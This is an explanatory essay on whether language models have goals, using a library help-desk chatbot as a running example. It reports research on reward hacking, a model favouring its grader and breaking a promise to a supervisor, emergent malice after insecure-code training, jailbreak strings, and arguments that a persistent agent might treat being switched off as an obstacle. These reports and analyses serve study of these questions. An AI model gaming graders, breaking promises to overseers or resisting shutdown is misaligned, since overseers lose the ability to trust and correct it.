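- Someone asks the model which actions would have led to a desired result, then carries them out. The library could have it complete the sentence "The book came back on Friday because on Monday we wrote". Researchers have built game-playing systems on this principle, called decision transformers.
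- The network develops goal-directed reasoning because this helps it predict. The rhymes that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose before writing its lines are a modest example. A network that predicts well only because doing so serves some other goal would be a much more serious case, and it remains speculative.
- Developers use reinforcement learning to train the model towards a goal. This is now a standard part of building language models.
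- Ordinary software asks the model to predict the results of several actions and picks the action with the best result. Butlin describes a hypothetical chatbot that could choose its replies this way by predicting how users would respond. Language models now often work in loops with other software, but in many of these systems the model proposes the next action itself.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears most directly on reinforcement learning, particularly reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how the developer scores a task, for example by writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports consistent reward hacking across a range of openly available models. The study was a replication of work at Anthropic. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only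 Setting*, that earlier work found that models that learned to hack went on to misbehave in many other ways, including sabotage. In the replication, this wider misbehaviour appeared in some tests but not reliably.

Reward hacking doesn't require a desire for reward. A model that always skips difficult tests may have learned only to skip them.

### Models that side with the grader

To test whether a model acts on its beliefs about its grader, researchers have to change those beliefs and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities. They used list comprehensions and for-loops, two interchangeable ways of writing repeated steps in code.

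They trained one copy of each version on invented articles and textbooks which implied that graders reward comprehensions while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers loops. They trained a second copy on documents that implied the reverse. Then they compared how often each copy wrote comprehensions:

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when the other authority does

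If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that wrote more comprehensions only because it had read about them would do so in both copies, so its gap would be close to zero.

The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. It stayed comparatively small when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities. The model's beliefs about the grader also affected its honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool. Beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether the model kept its promise much more in the late version than in the early one.

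To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. Its average gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This is good evidence that the measure detects something related to reward, but their definition of reward-seeking is broader than that of a reward optimiser. It covers any model that adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards, even if it would not tamper with the reward or give up the task to get it.

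*A Toy Environment for Exploring Reasoning About Reward* studies the same stage of o3's training with a simpler conflict, in which a hint about the reward contradicts a direct instruction about which number to output. The late version followed the hint more often than the early one. It sometimes followed the hint even when it was told that doing so would be misaligned, or that humans would review its reasoning if it did. In some cases it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff. The released version of o3, which had also gone through safety training, followed the hint less often than the late version.

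These results show that a model's behaviour can change with its beliefs about what earns reward, as we would expect if reward were one of its goals and not only what training selected for. But they don't show whether the model wants reward for its own sake. It might also seek a high score to avoid retraining that would change some other goal, and the researchers couldn't tell these motives apart. To do so, someone would have to find a case where a high score no longer protected the other goal, and convince the model that the case was real.

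## Whether the goal belongs to the network, the character or the conversation

The experiments on o3 tested whether "the model" seeks reward, but that phrase can refer to several different things. Suppose the library's hidden instructions introduce the help-desk chatbot as Paige, a friendly assistant. If someone says that the chatbot wants to please borrowers, the thing with the desire could be:

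- the network, meaning the frozen weights, which could also run a tutoring program or write a strict landlord's lines in a story;
- the character, Paige, whose words the network produces;
- one conversation, such as the exchange with the borrower whose book is late;
- the deployed product, which includes the hidden instructions and the ordinary software around the network.

A goal or desire can be correctly ascribed to one of these but not to another. If the library's software blocks every reply that mentions a fine, the product keeps borrowers from learning about fines, even if Paige is trying to tell them. Assuming a desire to please people may help predict what Paige writes but not what the landlord writes, although the same network produces both.

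### Goals that belong to characters

A common view is that goals belong to the characters. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) explains how a network could produce such characters. The beliefs and desires of the people who wrote the training text shaped what they wrote, so predicting that text well requires taking them into account. The network isn't committed to any particular set of beliefs and desires in advance, but a given context narrows down what the text's hypothetical author believes and wants. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an example in which a base version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a story. Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and in the model's continuation he gives her a lukewarm reference to protect his own chances. David's ambition explains the lukewarm reference, but nobody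 would say that the network wanted the job.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds apply the same idea to chatbots. Once the hidden instructions have described Paige, the most likely continuation is what someone who fits the description would write. They call this role play but warn that, unlike a human actor, who usually studies a part in advance, a language model doesn't settle on a single part.

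They illustrate the difference with the game of twenty questions. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object, puts some yes-or-no questions to it, gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user has the software generate that last reply again, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. This couldn't happen if it had chosen an object at the start. (A model that writes out hidden reasoning could record an object there and stick to it.)

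The library's instructions leave it similarly open what Paige is like. Following a writer known as janus, Shanahan and colleagues describe the model as a simulator whose possible characters are all those consistent with the text so far. Suppose the instructions fit a candid Paige with a probability of 80% and a flattering Paige with a probability of 20%. When the truth is unwelcome, the candid Paige gives the welcome answer 10% of the time, and the flattering one 90%. The chance that a borrower gets the welcome answer is:

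0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

If sampling produces that answer, it becomes part of the context, and the flattering Paige is now the more likely author, at 0.18/0.26 = 69%. The next time the truth is unwelcome in that conversation, the chance of a welcome answer is 0.31 × 0.1 + 0.69 × 0.9 = 0.65. A random draw has made this Paige more likely to aim to please, while another borrower who asked the same question may be talking to a candid one. The calculation doesn't require the network to contain a separate representation of each character, and Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether it does.

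Users can also change the character, sometimes without meaning to. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users with blackmail and told others that it loved them. Shanahan and colleagues point out that rejected lovers and rogue AI systems are familiar figures in fiction, so a model is more likely to produce their lines when a conversation starts to resemble such a story. The researchers deny that these episodes revealed what the network really wanted. In their view, a character can appear to have goals, but the simulator has none, "not even simulated versions".

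They admit that the difference between playing an agent and being one matters less once the role play has real effects, for example through email. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan adds that a longer lifetime and a lasting memory might narrow the gap between role play and authentic desire. The help-desk chatbot has neither a longer lifetime nor a lasting memory.

### Whether an agent stands behind the character

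Some people suspect that the network has goals of its own and plays its characters to serve them. They often picture it as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. Marks and colleagues compare such a network to an actor playing Hamlet who makes the character argue for raising actors' salaries.

Training might give a network one goal, perhaps to do with predicting text, whatever the characters it produces want. One defence of this idea imagines an agent that loves making small balls move exactly as Newton's laws require. Someone could arrange the balls so that their motion simulates a would-be conqueror or, after a slight change, a person who only wants some ice cream. The simulated agents have very different goals, but the agent that moves the balls keeps the same goal.

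Critics reply that this confuses two claims. The behavioural claim is that a goal predicts what the system does. The mechanistic claim is that the system contains a representation of the goal and compares it with what it perceives when it selects an action. Since the network can produce both the conqueror's words and the ice-cream lover's, the only behavioural goal that fits all its outputs is something like predicting the next token. We can't judge from that goal whether the network is safe, and we can't use it to predict what Paige will say about a fine unless we also know what Paige is like. People who believe in a hidden agent are making the mechanistic claim, and a goal general enough to fit every output is no evidence for it.

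The critics seem right about the evidence, but they haven't shown that there is no hidden agent. The agent with the balls has a goal, and an observer could discover it by blocking a ball and seeing whether the agent pushes harder. For a network, similar evidence would be outputs that serve the same end across many characters, even when that end doesn't suit them.

### Training as the selection of a character

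Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, use the role-play view to explain training. In pretraining, the network learns to simulate many characters. Later training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant, and its traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. They predict what a training example will teach by asking what sort of character would give the example's reply to its prompt.

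This helps explain why a model that Betley and colleagues trained to write insecure code also began to express a desire to harm people. The code had nothing to do with harming people, but a person who slips security flaws into someone else's program is more likely than most to be malicious. If the training prompts include explicit requests for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the wider change doesn't occur. At the help desk, training that rewarded false assurances about fines might make Paige less honest about other things too, unless the prompts had included requests for them.

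Marks and colleagues leave open whether all of a chatbot's goals come from the Assistant. At the opposite extreme from the shoggoth, they describe the network as an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a simple mechanism, or "router", selects which character to play.

In their example, developers train a model to answer questions well but deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could play Alice, who knows what happened and lies. Or it could play an honest Alice most of the time and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial is sincere and Alice never gets the question, so the system withholds information it has although neither character is trying to hide anything. In this second case, we could predict the denials by ascribing a goal to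 the network or the product, but not by ascribing one to Alice or Bob.

In one experiment by Marks and colleagues, the Assistant's preferences affected text outside the Assistant's own turns. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user says a coin toss will decide which of two tasks it gets. Heads leads to a probability problem about dice, one of the model's most preferred tasks, and tails to a program for poisoning a city's water supply, one of its least preferred. The message breaks off just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants with different tasks, half of them with heads and tails swapped, the model systematically favoured whichever result led to the preferred task. The base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

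If the trained network were a neutral simulator of everyone except the Assistant, the user's coin should have been fair. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences itself, or the Assistant's traits may affect other text the network writes. The result gives little support to the idea of an alien goal, because the Assistant already has these preferences. Marks and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using the usual chat formatting, and it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file. They see such continuations as evidence against a strong version of the shoggoth view, since the model shows no sign of pursuing coherent goals when it isn't writing as the Assistant.

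### A conversation as the thing with goals

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers instead argues that a user interacts with a "quasi-agent" that exists only in one thread of conversation. A system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the desire. Interpretationists would say that this is all a desire is, but Chalmers adds "quasi" to avoid taking a side. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes him as saying that a quasi-desire requires little, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map can have one.

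Chalmers arrives at the thread by ruling out other candidates for what the user is talking to. He rejects the weights because they are only numbers and compute nothing until a machine runs them. He rejects the machine because it serves many users at once, and because a conversation may move to another machine between replies. He also rejects the model as implemented by a succession of machines, because a service can switch models mid-conversation without seeming to replace what the user is talking to. This leaves the thread, a series of processing steps that each receive the conversation's history from the step before. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares it to an online shopping cart, which is real and persists although it runs on many machines around the world.

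On this account, two borrowers who write to Paige on the same afternoon are talking to two quasi-agents, and one may have a quasi-desire to please that the other lacks. Congdon objects that even a thread may be less unified than it seems. Some networks send different tokens through different sets of weights, and someone could in principle alternate between two companies' models with each token. He hasn't tried this, but he expects the reply would still be coherent.

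The philosopher Jonathan Birch uses similar facts to argue that the lasting companion is an illusion. One reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia, with only a transcript to connect them. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, think he is looking in the wrong place, because the character arises between the user and the model as each predicts the other, rather than inside any network. Drawing on Dennett's real patterns, they argue that the character plausibly has a mind if we need to ascribe beliefs and desires to it to predict the conversation efficiently. They contrast the character with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*, whose supposed desires aren't needed for such predictions.

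Keeling and Street's argument holds only if nothing beneath the character explains its behavior better than the character's own goals do. In their example, Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a rambling bard in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Knowing that the queen snaps at bards who speak out of turn helps to predict the game, but Keeling and Street deny that she has a mind, because the players' minds explain the game more simply and reliably. If the network had goals of its own that explained Paige's replies better than Paige's goals did, the same reasoning would count against Paige having goals. Who has the goal therefore depends partly on whether the network has such goals, the subject of the dispute about the shoggoth.

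Someone who only wants to predict the next reply can take the intentional stance toward a single conversation without settling that dispute or assuming that anything persists after the conversation ends. If Paige has agreed with everything a borrower has said so far, the borrower can expect more agreement. A developer who wants to stop the flattery also needs to know how training changed the network to produce it.

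### When a change of prompt changes the goal

Goldstein and Levinstein raise an objection, taken from Shanahan and others, that a model whose behaviour changes so much with the wording of a question hardly seems to be choosing various means to one end. This objection is easier to assess once we distinguish the network, the character and the conversation.

Their first reply is that each session with a language model may involve a different agent. If someone asks for a poem one day and a game of chess the next, the agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. We can use MEG to compare this reply with the claim that the network has a single goal. Suppose the library tries two versions of Paige's instructions and counts only questions on which the correct and welcome answers differ. The chatbot gives the welcome answer 90% of the time when the instructions call Paige "warm"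 and 10% of the time when they call her "exact". With four possible replies, "please the user" scores 0.95 for the warm Paige. Across equal numbers of both kinds of conversation, the chatbot gives the welcome answer half the time and the score is only 0.14, so a desire to please describes the warm Paige much better than it describes the network.

This reply can make it too easy to attribute goals. If every change of wording creates a new agent, each goal may fit only the replies we used to identify it. The chess player avoids this problem because the aim of winning predicts many later moves in the same session. When a borrower asks Paige one question and leaves, there are no later replies to predict, so the evidence that Paige wants to please has to come from other conversations with the same instructions. For a help desk, it is therefore more useful to attribute the goal to the character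 than to the single conversation.

Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest in reply that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied outputs. They add that inconsistent statements might then be evidence of lying rather than of a lack of beliefs. This suggestion can be tested, because a chatbot that aims to please should change its answer when the borrower's hopes change, but not when he writes "overdue" instead of "late". If replacing that one word reverses the answer, a desire to please doesn't explain the reversal.

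Congdon extends the objection to a larger change in context. If a user tells a model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs "invert instantly", and he concludes that they are context-dependent predictions rather than psychological states. But a human actor would also start talking like a villain if a director asked for one. The inversion is evidence against ascribing the villain's or the assistant's goals to the whole network, but we would expect it if those goals belong to characters. Congdon accepts that some preferences persist across contexts, such as Claude models' support for animal welfare, but he thinks few do. Defenders of quasi-desires answer that a consistent core is enough to support many ascriptions. Critics fear that people who rely on such a core will be badly surprised when the context changes.

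It is harder to explain changes that nobody intended as a request for a new role. Marks and colleagues report several:

- Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' activations that tracks how closely the current character resembles the Assistant. Some kinds of conversation, including emotional ones, made models drift away from the Assistant and behave less like it.
- Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked a chatbot to repeat a word such as "company" many times. It eventually stopped and produced text resembling its pretraining data.
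- Zou and colleagues (2023) used a search algorithm to find strings of near-gibberish that made models comply with harmful requests.

The repetition case fits the distinction between network and character, because the character breaks down while the network keeps producing text. Marks and colleagues think the gibberish disrupts how the network simulates the Assistant, much as a drunk author might write a character badly. They doubt that it leads the network to model the Assistant as more compliant. Their explanation may be right, but the same reasoning could be used to explain away any inconvenient result. Anyone who says that a network is simulating a character badly needs an independent way to distinguish this from simulating a character with different goals.

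Goldstein and Levinstein report the philosopher Raphaël Millière's argument that current alignment training, such as fine-tuning on human ratings, produces only shallow dispositions. This training makes certain behaviour likely in response to certain prompts, but it doesn't teach a model to reason about which of its values should prevail. Goldstein and Levinstein add that pretraining, fine-tuning, hidden instructions and the user's requests all shape what a model does, with no clear order of priority among them. If competing dispositions describe the behaviour better than a coherent set of desires does, the interpretationist case for goals is weaker.

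The help-desk chatbot might be instructed to be accurate, while raters have rewarded it for warmth. A borrower might then write that he has had an awful week and just wants to hear that everything is all right. A person with both aims could mention the fine gently. A chatbot with shallow dispositions might be swayed by the most recent or most emotional words, and then do the opposite for a similar borrower. It would be evidence of shallowness if the way the chatbot resolved the conflict depended on wording that has no bearing on accuracy or kindness. Conflict alone isn't evidence, since people also have conflicting desires.

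### A model that has only one role

A single-purpose model seems to avoid much of this difficulty. Paige's instructions are the same in every conversation, and the library never uses the network to play a landlord or a villain. As long as that stays true, "Paige wants to please" and "the network wants to please" predict the same replies, and the librarian doesn't have to choose between them.

But the library writes only part of the context, and borrowers write the rest. A borrower might ask Paige to answer as his grandmother, who never made anyone pay for anything. If the software allows only four replies, the chatbot can't imitate the grandmother's voice, but the request could still change which reply it chooses. Ordinary differences in phrasing could too. To measure their effect, the librarian can write each of a hundred questions about late books in ten ways, keeping the facts and what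 the borrower hopes to hear the same, and count how often the chatbot's choice of reply changes. If it rarely changes, the objection from instability has little force against ascribing goals to the chatbot in this job.

The water company's program returns the name of a department, so its output isn't obviously the speech of any character. It reads one complaint at a time, so there is hardly a conversation either. Any goal would have to belong to the network or to the product as a whole.

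The network has only one role because of how the library uses it, not because of its weights. It could still write the landlord's lines, and ordinary questions may never raise the conflicts that would show how shallow Paige's honesty is. If the library rewrites the instructions to make Paige stricter, the old Paige's replies may be a poor guide to what the new one will tell a borrower about his fine, even though the weights are the same.

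## How answering in a chat differs from acting over time

The library could also give the chatbot a longer task without changing its weights. The chatbot would have to get a late book back rather than answer a question about it. This might take three weeks, several emails and a change of plan when one of them bounces. It is more tempting to say that a system wants something if it can do this than if it only answers questions. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares thinks there is a good reason for that. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he argues that being good at long tasks and wanting things are more or less the same fact about a system.

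### Wanting as getting round obstacles

Soares says a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, so his definition combines plasticity with persistence. He makes no claim about what happens inside the system.

He illustrates this with an example he paraphrases from Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out the oranges someone had put in it, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start talking about its goals, whatever mechanism made it behave this way.

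His other example is chess. A program that wins however its opponent moves is reliably steering the board towards checkmate, as though checkmate were its goal. Soares treats chess as a partial exception to his observation in 2023 that AI systems were bad at most long tasks and showed little sign of wanting anything. The exception is narrow because a chess program deals only with obstacles that legal moves can create, and won't pick up the pieces if someone knocks the board over.

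His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Long tasks in the real world keep producing obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. A system that wandered off towards a new target at each obstacle wouldn't reliably finish.
3. So a system that reliably finishes long tasks keeps turning back towards some target.
4. Turning back towards a target in this way is what wanting it means, in the behavioural sense.

Soares says the connection feels almost tautological to him, and given his definition it nearly is. His most disputable claim is that a system can't finish a long task by following a plan made at the start. He has defended this elsewhere by pointing out how large the plan would have to be. If getting the book back takes ten steps and each step can turn out in four ways, a complete plan has to cover 4¹⁰ sequences of results, or about a million. It is far easier to keep running a reasoner that looks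 at what happened and works out what to do next. For the same reason, a chess program can't print all its moves before the game begins.

Soares also claims, with less argument, that the target a system keeps returning to needn't be the one its developers trained it to pursue. His example is again evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes, yet people still invented birth control. He worries that a system skilled at removing obstacles will treat an attempt to switch it off as one more obstacle. Whether it would depends on its target. A system whose target is getting the book back has a reason to keep going when the librarian tells it to stop, but one whose target is doing what the library asks doesn't.

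### How long the tasks are now

Arithmetic shows why persistence might be associated with longer tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 36% of such tasks. If it also notices and repairs four out of five mistakes, only 1% of steps leave an uncorrected mistake, and it will finish 82%. With 100 steps, it will finish 0.6% of tasks without repairs and 37% with them, so the ability to recover matters much more on longer tasks.

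But a system that never corrects its mistakes would do just as well if it made them on only 1% of steps. Success at longer tasks may therefore reflect fewer mistakes rather than better recovery, so it doesn't prove that a system can get around obstacles.

The usual measure of task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers time human experts on each task and fit a curve to a model's successes and failures. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It doesn't measure how long a model can run on its own, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

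METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. This fits what Soares had noticed in 2023, but the difficulty has since shrunk quickly. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours. According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve.

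METR's old set of tasks had become too easy to measure the best models well, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives results on a new set that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or increases about tenfold each year.

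The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human timings are systematically off by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

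What counts as one task matters more for Soares's argument. METR doesn't regard a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand. This is close to the kind of obstacle Soares had in mind. By the same standard, a chatbot that answers a thousand borrowers in a day has done a one-minute task a thousand times.

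METR's long tasks are still tidier than most work, since they are self-contained and mostly have clear criteria for success. Models do worse when these conditions don't hold:

- METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One recent model did reach "borderline above the bar".
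- Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee.
- Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, models there managed real tasks of about 16 and 9 minutes, while the forecasts were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours.

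We would expect this gap if models had become better at carrying out long tasks than at recovering from surprises. But it could have other causes, such as models not knowing what colleagues know about a project. Either way, the observation that prompted Soares's argument is out of date. If he is right, systems that can debug software for the equivalent of a week want things in his sense, at least while debugging.

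### Planning for a goal without having it

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Soares's post that a system may be good at identifying which action would best achieve X without wanting X. He suggested testing this by asking the same system how to achieve Y. If it answers just as well, it may simply be good at working out which actions lead to which outcomes.

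A librarian could ask the chatbot how to get an overdue book back from a borrower whose email address no longer works. It might suggest a letter, then a phone call, then a message through the branch he visits. She could then ask how a borrower might keep a book as long as possible. If the chatbot is equally resourceful, its first answer shows that it can plan around obstacles, but not that it has the goal of getting books returned.

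Christiano also thought Soares was protecting his view from the evidence. Models were getting better at increasingly long tasks without seeming to want anything, and Christiano thought this should already have changed the minds of people who expected models that could do such tasks to want things. He asked for an example of a task that no system could do without wanting something. One commenter proposed a system trading on its own behalf, but this is a weak example because trading on one's own behalf already implies wanting what one trades for.

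Christiano does expect more capable systems to want things, but for a different reason. He thinks a system that earns high rewards in many situations is likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes with it. This tendency would grow with general competence and wouldn't depend especially on long tasks. The experiments on o3 give this view some support, since the model sided with its grader more often as reinforcement learning went on, even over a choice as small as how to write a loop. The support is limited because that training may also have included long tasks.

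A user can ask a model again after each new development, even if real tasks are too unpredictable for a single question and answer, as a defender of Soares could reply. One commenter imagined a developer who wants a model to work towards an objective six months away. A person reviews each hour of the model's work and rates how much its actions seem to help. A model trained this way might aim only to take actions that the reviewer will think helpful, and the project could still get finished.

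The commenter compared this to a company, where employees can complete a project that takes years even though each is only trying to satisfy a manager. Another participant pointed out that such employees do want something. The commenter agreed but doubted that what they want has to be as long-term as the project. The commenter left open whether a system trained on hourly approval could compete with one trained on final results.

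### Where the system ends

Another way to defend Soares is to attribute the goal to a larger system that includes the model. Suppose the library writes a scaffold, a program that checks every morning whether the late book is back. If it isn't, the program sends the model a record of what has happened, prompts it for the next step in getting the book back, and carries out that step. On Monday, the model suggests an email. The email bounces, so on Tuesday the model suggests a letter.

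The model has only answered two questions, but the model and scaffold together keep trying until the book comes back, so by Soares's definition they want the book. METR's results also describe models combined with scaffolds, because METR gives each model a scaffold that supplies tools and manages the loop.

A commenter trying to state this side's case fairly added that people have a reason to keep extending such systems, because a system that removes more obstacles is more useful. Its users therefore give it more freedom to act, and it could eventually become dangerous even if nobody had ever trained a network with goals about the outside world. The commenter thought other pressures would probably prevent this.

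Christiano answered that if wanting X means no more than this, the user controls what the system wants and can change it by changing the prompt. He said the argument conflates two claims. The first is that a system wanted a result because someone used it to get that result. The second is that the system wants something it will protect from the people in charge. The library's scaffold makes the first claim true almost by definition but gives no evidence for the second.

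Another participant added that people design and understand the prompts and scaffolds of such agents, and can often read the intermediate goals in the model's written reasoning. The network is the part that nobody understands well, and it needn't have any long-term goal of its own.

A defender of Soares replied that wanting still counts as wanting when it is transparent. The defender argued that the post's title doesn't mention hidden or uncontrollable wants, and that people should settle whether long tasks involve wanting before discussing whether anyone can control it. Christiano said that in that case he would rather show people examples of language model agents achieving goals. The defender answered that he already explained the danger in almost those words.

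So part of the disagreement was about where to draw the system's boundary. Around the network alone, there may be no lasting aim to find. Around the network and the scaffold, there is one, and the library wrote it down. The librarian can investigate where an aim comes from by changing one part at a time:

- She can replace the network with another company's. If the system still pursues the book in the same way, it didn't need any special attachment to books in the first network.
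- She can change the daily question so that it asks how to let this borrower keep the book longer. If the system now works just as hard at that, the aim came from the question.
- If the original network keeps steering borrowers towards returning their books after she has changed the question, something in its weights is responsible. It may be a goal or only a habit.

Moving the boundary leaves open what training puts into the weights. The participant who described agents as transparent said they would stop being transparent if developers used a lot of reinforcement learning and most of the agents' ability came from it. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has since driven gains in coding and mathematics. This removes one reason people had in 2023 for assuming that agents have no aims beyond their instructions, though it doesn't show that current agents have such aims.

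### Good news and bad news about the same ability

In a later review of Soares's post, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes said he thinks its main insight is correct and important, though not new. People who fear AI may be relieved that language models don't try hard to reach distant goals on their own. Investors who hope AI will one day found and run companies see this as a problem to fix, and if they fix it, people who fear AI will lose that reason for relief.

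Byrnes sees a similar connection between reward hacking and the unconventional solutions that people praise. Before METR counts an agent's successes, its reviewers look for runs in which the agent may have got the score without doing the task.

He nevertheless voted strongly against including the post in a selection of the best posts of 2023. He found it unclear what it was arguing for and against. It also gave the impression of arguing that disaster is likely, although nothing in it proves this, and it didn't discuss three well-known ways to avoid one:

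- A system can want a distant outcome and also want to act with integrity, and the second want can win when they conflict.
- Its want might work internally in a way that never makes treachery look attractive.
- People could decide not to build systems that pursue distant goals on their own, for example by keeping a person involved in each decision.

The first possibility also limits what anyone can conclude from persistence. If the library's agent keeps trying after an email bounces and a branch turns out to be closed, the librarian learns that it persists when it has honest alternatives. To learn what it does when they run out, she needs a case where the only way left to get the book back is to falsely threaten the borrower with prosecution. An agent that gives up then may want the book as much as one that sends the threat.

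### When speaking is the only way to act

An ordinary chat gives an observer much less evidence about a model's goals than watching it act over time. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which an observer who knows two can often guess the third. An observer of a language model knows neither its beliefs nor its desires, and would have to infer both from its actions.

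The strongest evidence that a person is deceiving someone is that she acts against what she claims to believe. In a chat, though, the model's only actions are its statements. It is easy to catch a chatbot in a contradiction, but only between one statement and another. If a library's help-desk chatbot tells one borrower that the library charges fines and another that it doesn't, neither reply is better evidence of what the chatbot believes. The same is true when it says it aims to be accurate and then flatters someone.

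The paper suggests that coding models and other software agents may offer better evidence. Suppose the library's chatbot can also edit accounts. It assures a borrower that he owes nothing, then adds a fine to his account. The entry suggests that the chatbot has the information about fines and that its reply served some purpose other than informing him.

Both a chatbot and an agent with tools produce text that can have effects. A reply to a borrower may affect whether he pays, and a scaffold carries out a written instruction to edit his account. But an agent with tools can do one thing and say another, so an observer can compare its actions with its words. It may also have to choose whom to contact, unlike a chatbot that answers everyone who writes to it. If the agent may send only ten emails a day and there are fifty late books, its choice of borrowers reveals something about its priorities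 that a description of them wouldn't.

### Four versions of the help desk

Comparing four versions of the chatbot makes these differences clearer. In all four, the weights are frozen and the software lets the chatbot write freely.

| Version | Do its outputs affect its later inputs? | Which obstacles can it meet? | What would show that it persists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives one reply | Only while it is writing, because each token joins the context | Those that the question mentions, or a change to the half-written reply | It corrects a false opening that someone else inserted |
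| Holds a long conversation | Yes, through the borrower's answers | Misunderstandings, objections and changes of subject | It returns to the same end by a different route, without a reminder |
| Has memory and tools | Yes, through borrowers, records and other systems, over weeks | Bounced emails, closed branches and other people's decisions | It tries other means on later days and stops once the book is back |
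| Trained on how long users stay | Yes, as in a long conversation | Borrowers who have what they need and want to leave | It finds new ways to keep them when the usual ones fail |

The librarian can learn a good deal about the plasticity of the single-reply version by asking it many different questions, but hardly anything about its persistence, because the chatbot receives no input after it replies.

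A long conversation can test whether a chatbot pursues a goal, but the persistence may come from the user. Suppose a library borrower wants to renew a book and can't log in. The chatbot tells him how to reset his password, the reset email doesn't arrive, and the chatbot gives him a number to call. It has offered a second means to the same end, but each of his messages asked for help with the renewal, so a chatbot that only answers the latest message would have done the same. It would be a better test if he asked about opening hours after the reset failed. If the chatbot answers him and then brings up the unfinished renewal, it is supplying some of the direction itself.

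A scaffold can hide the same problem in the version with memory and tools. If the program prompts the model every morning with the question of how to get the book back, the program is keeping track of the goal. The librarian could remove that question and leave only the record of emails and letters. An agent that carries on from the record alone depends less on reminders, although it may be inferring from the record what someone wants it to do. It may also lose track of the goal during a long run, a kind of drift that experimenters have measured. Whether the agent stops matters as much as whether it continues, because an agent that still sends letters after the book is back was following a routine or had some other goal.

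The version trained on how long users stay may look just like the one that holds long conversations, with no memory and no tools, but their training histories differ. If the developer rewarded whole conversations for their length, training favoured early replies that made later messages more likely. That gives the librarian a reason to suspect a goal that neither she nor the borrower chose. Christiano's point about prompts is less reassuring here, because the prompt contains no instruction to keep people talking. She might suppress the behaviour by instructing the chatbot to be brief, but she would first have to notice it.

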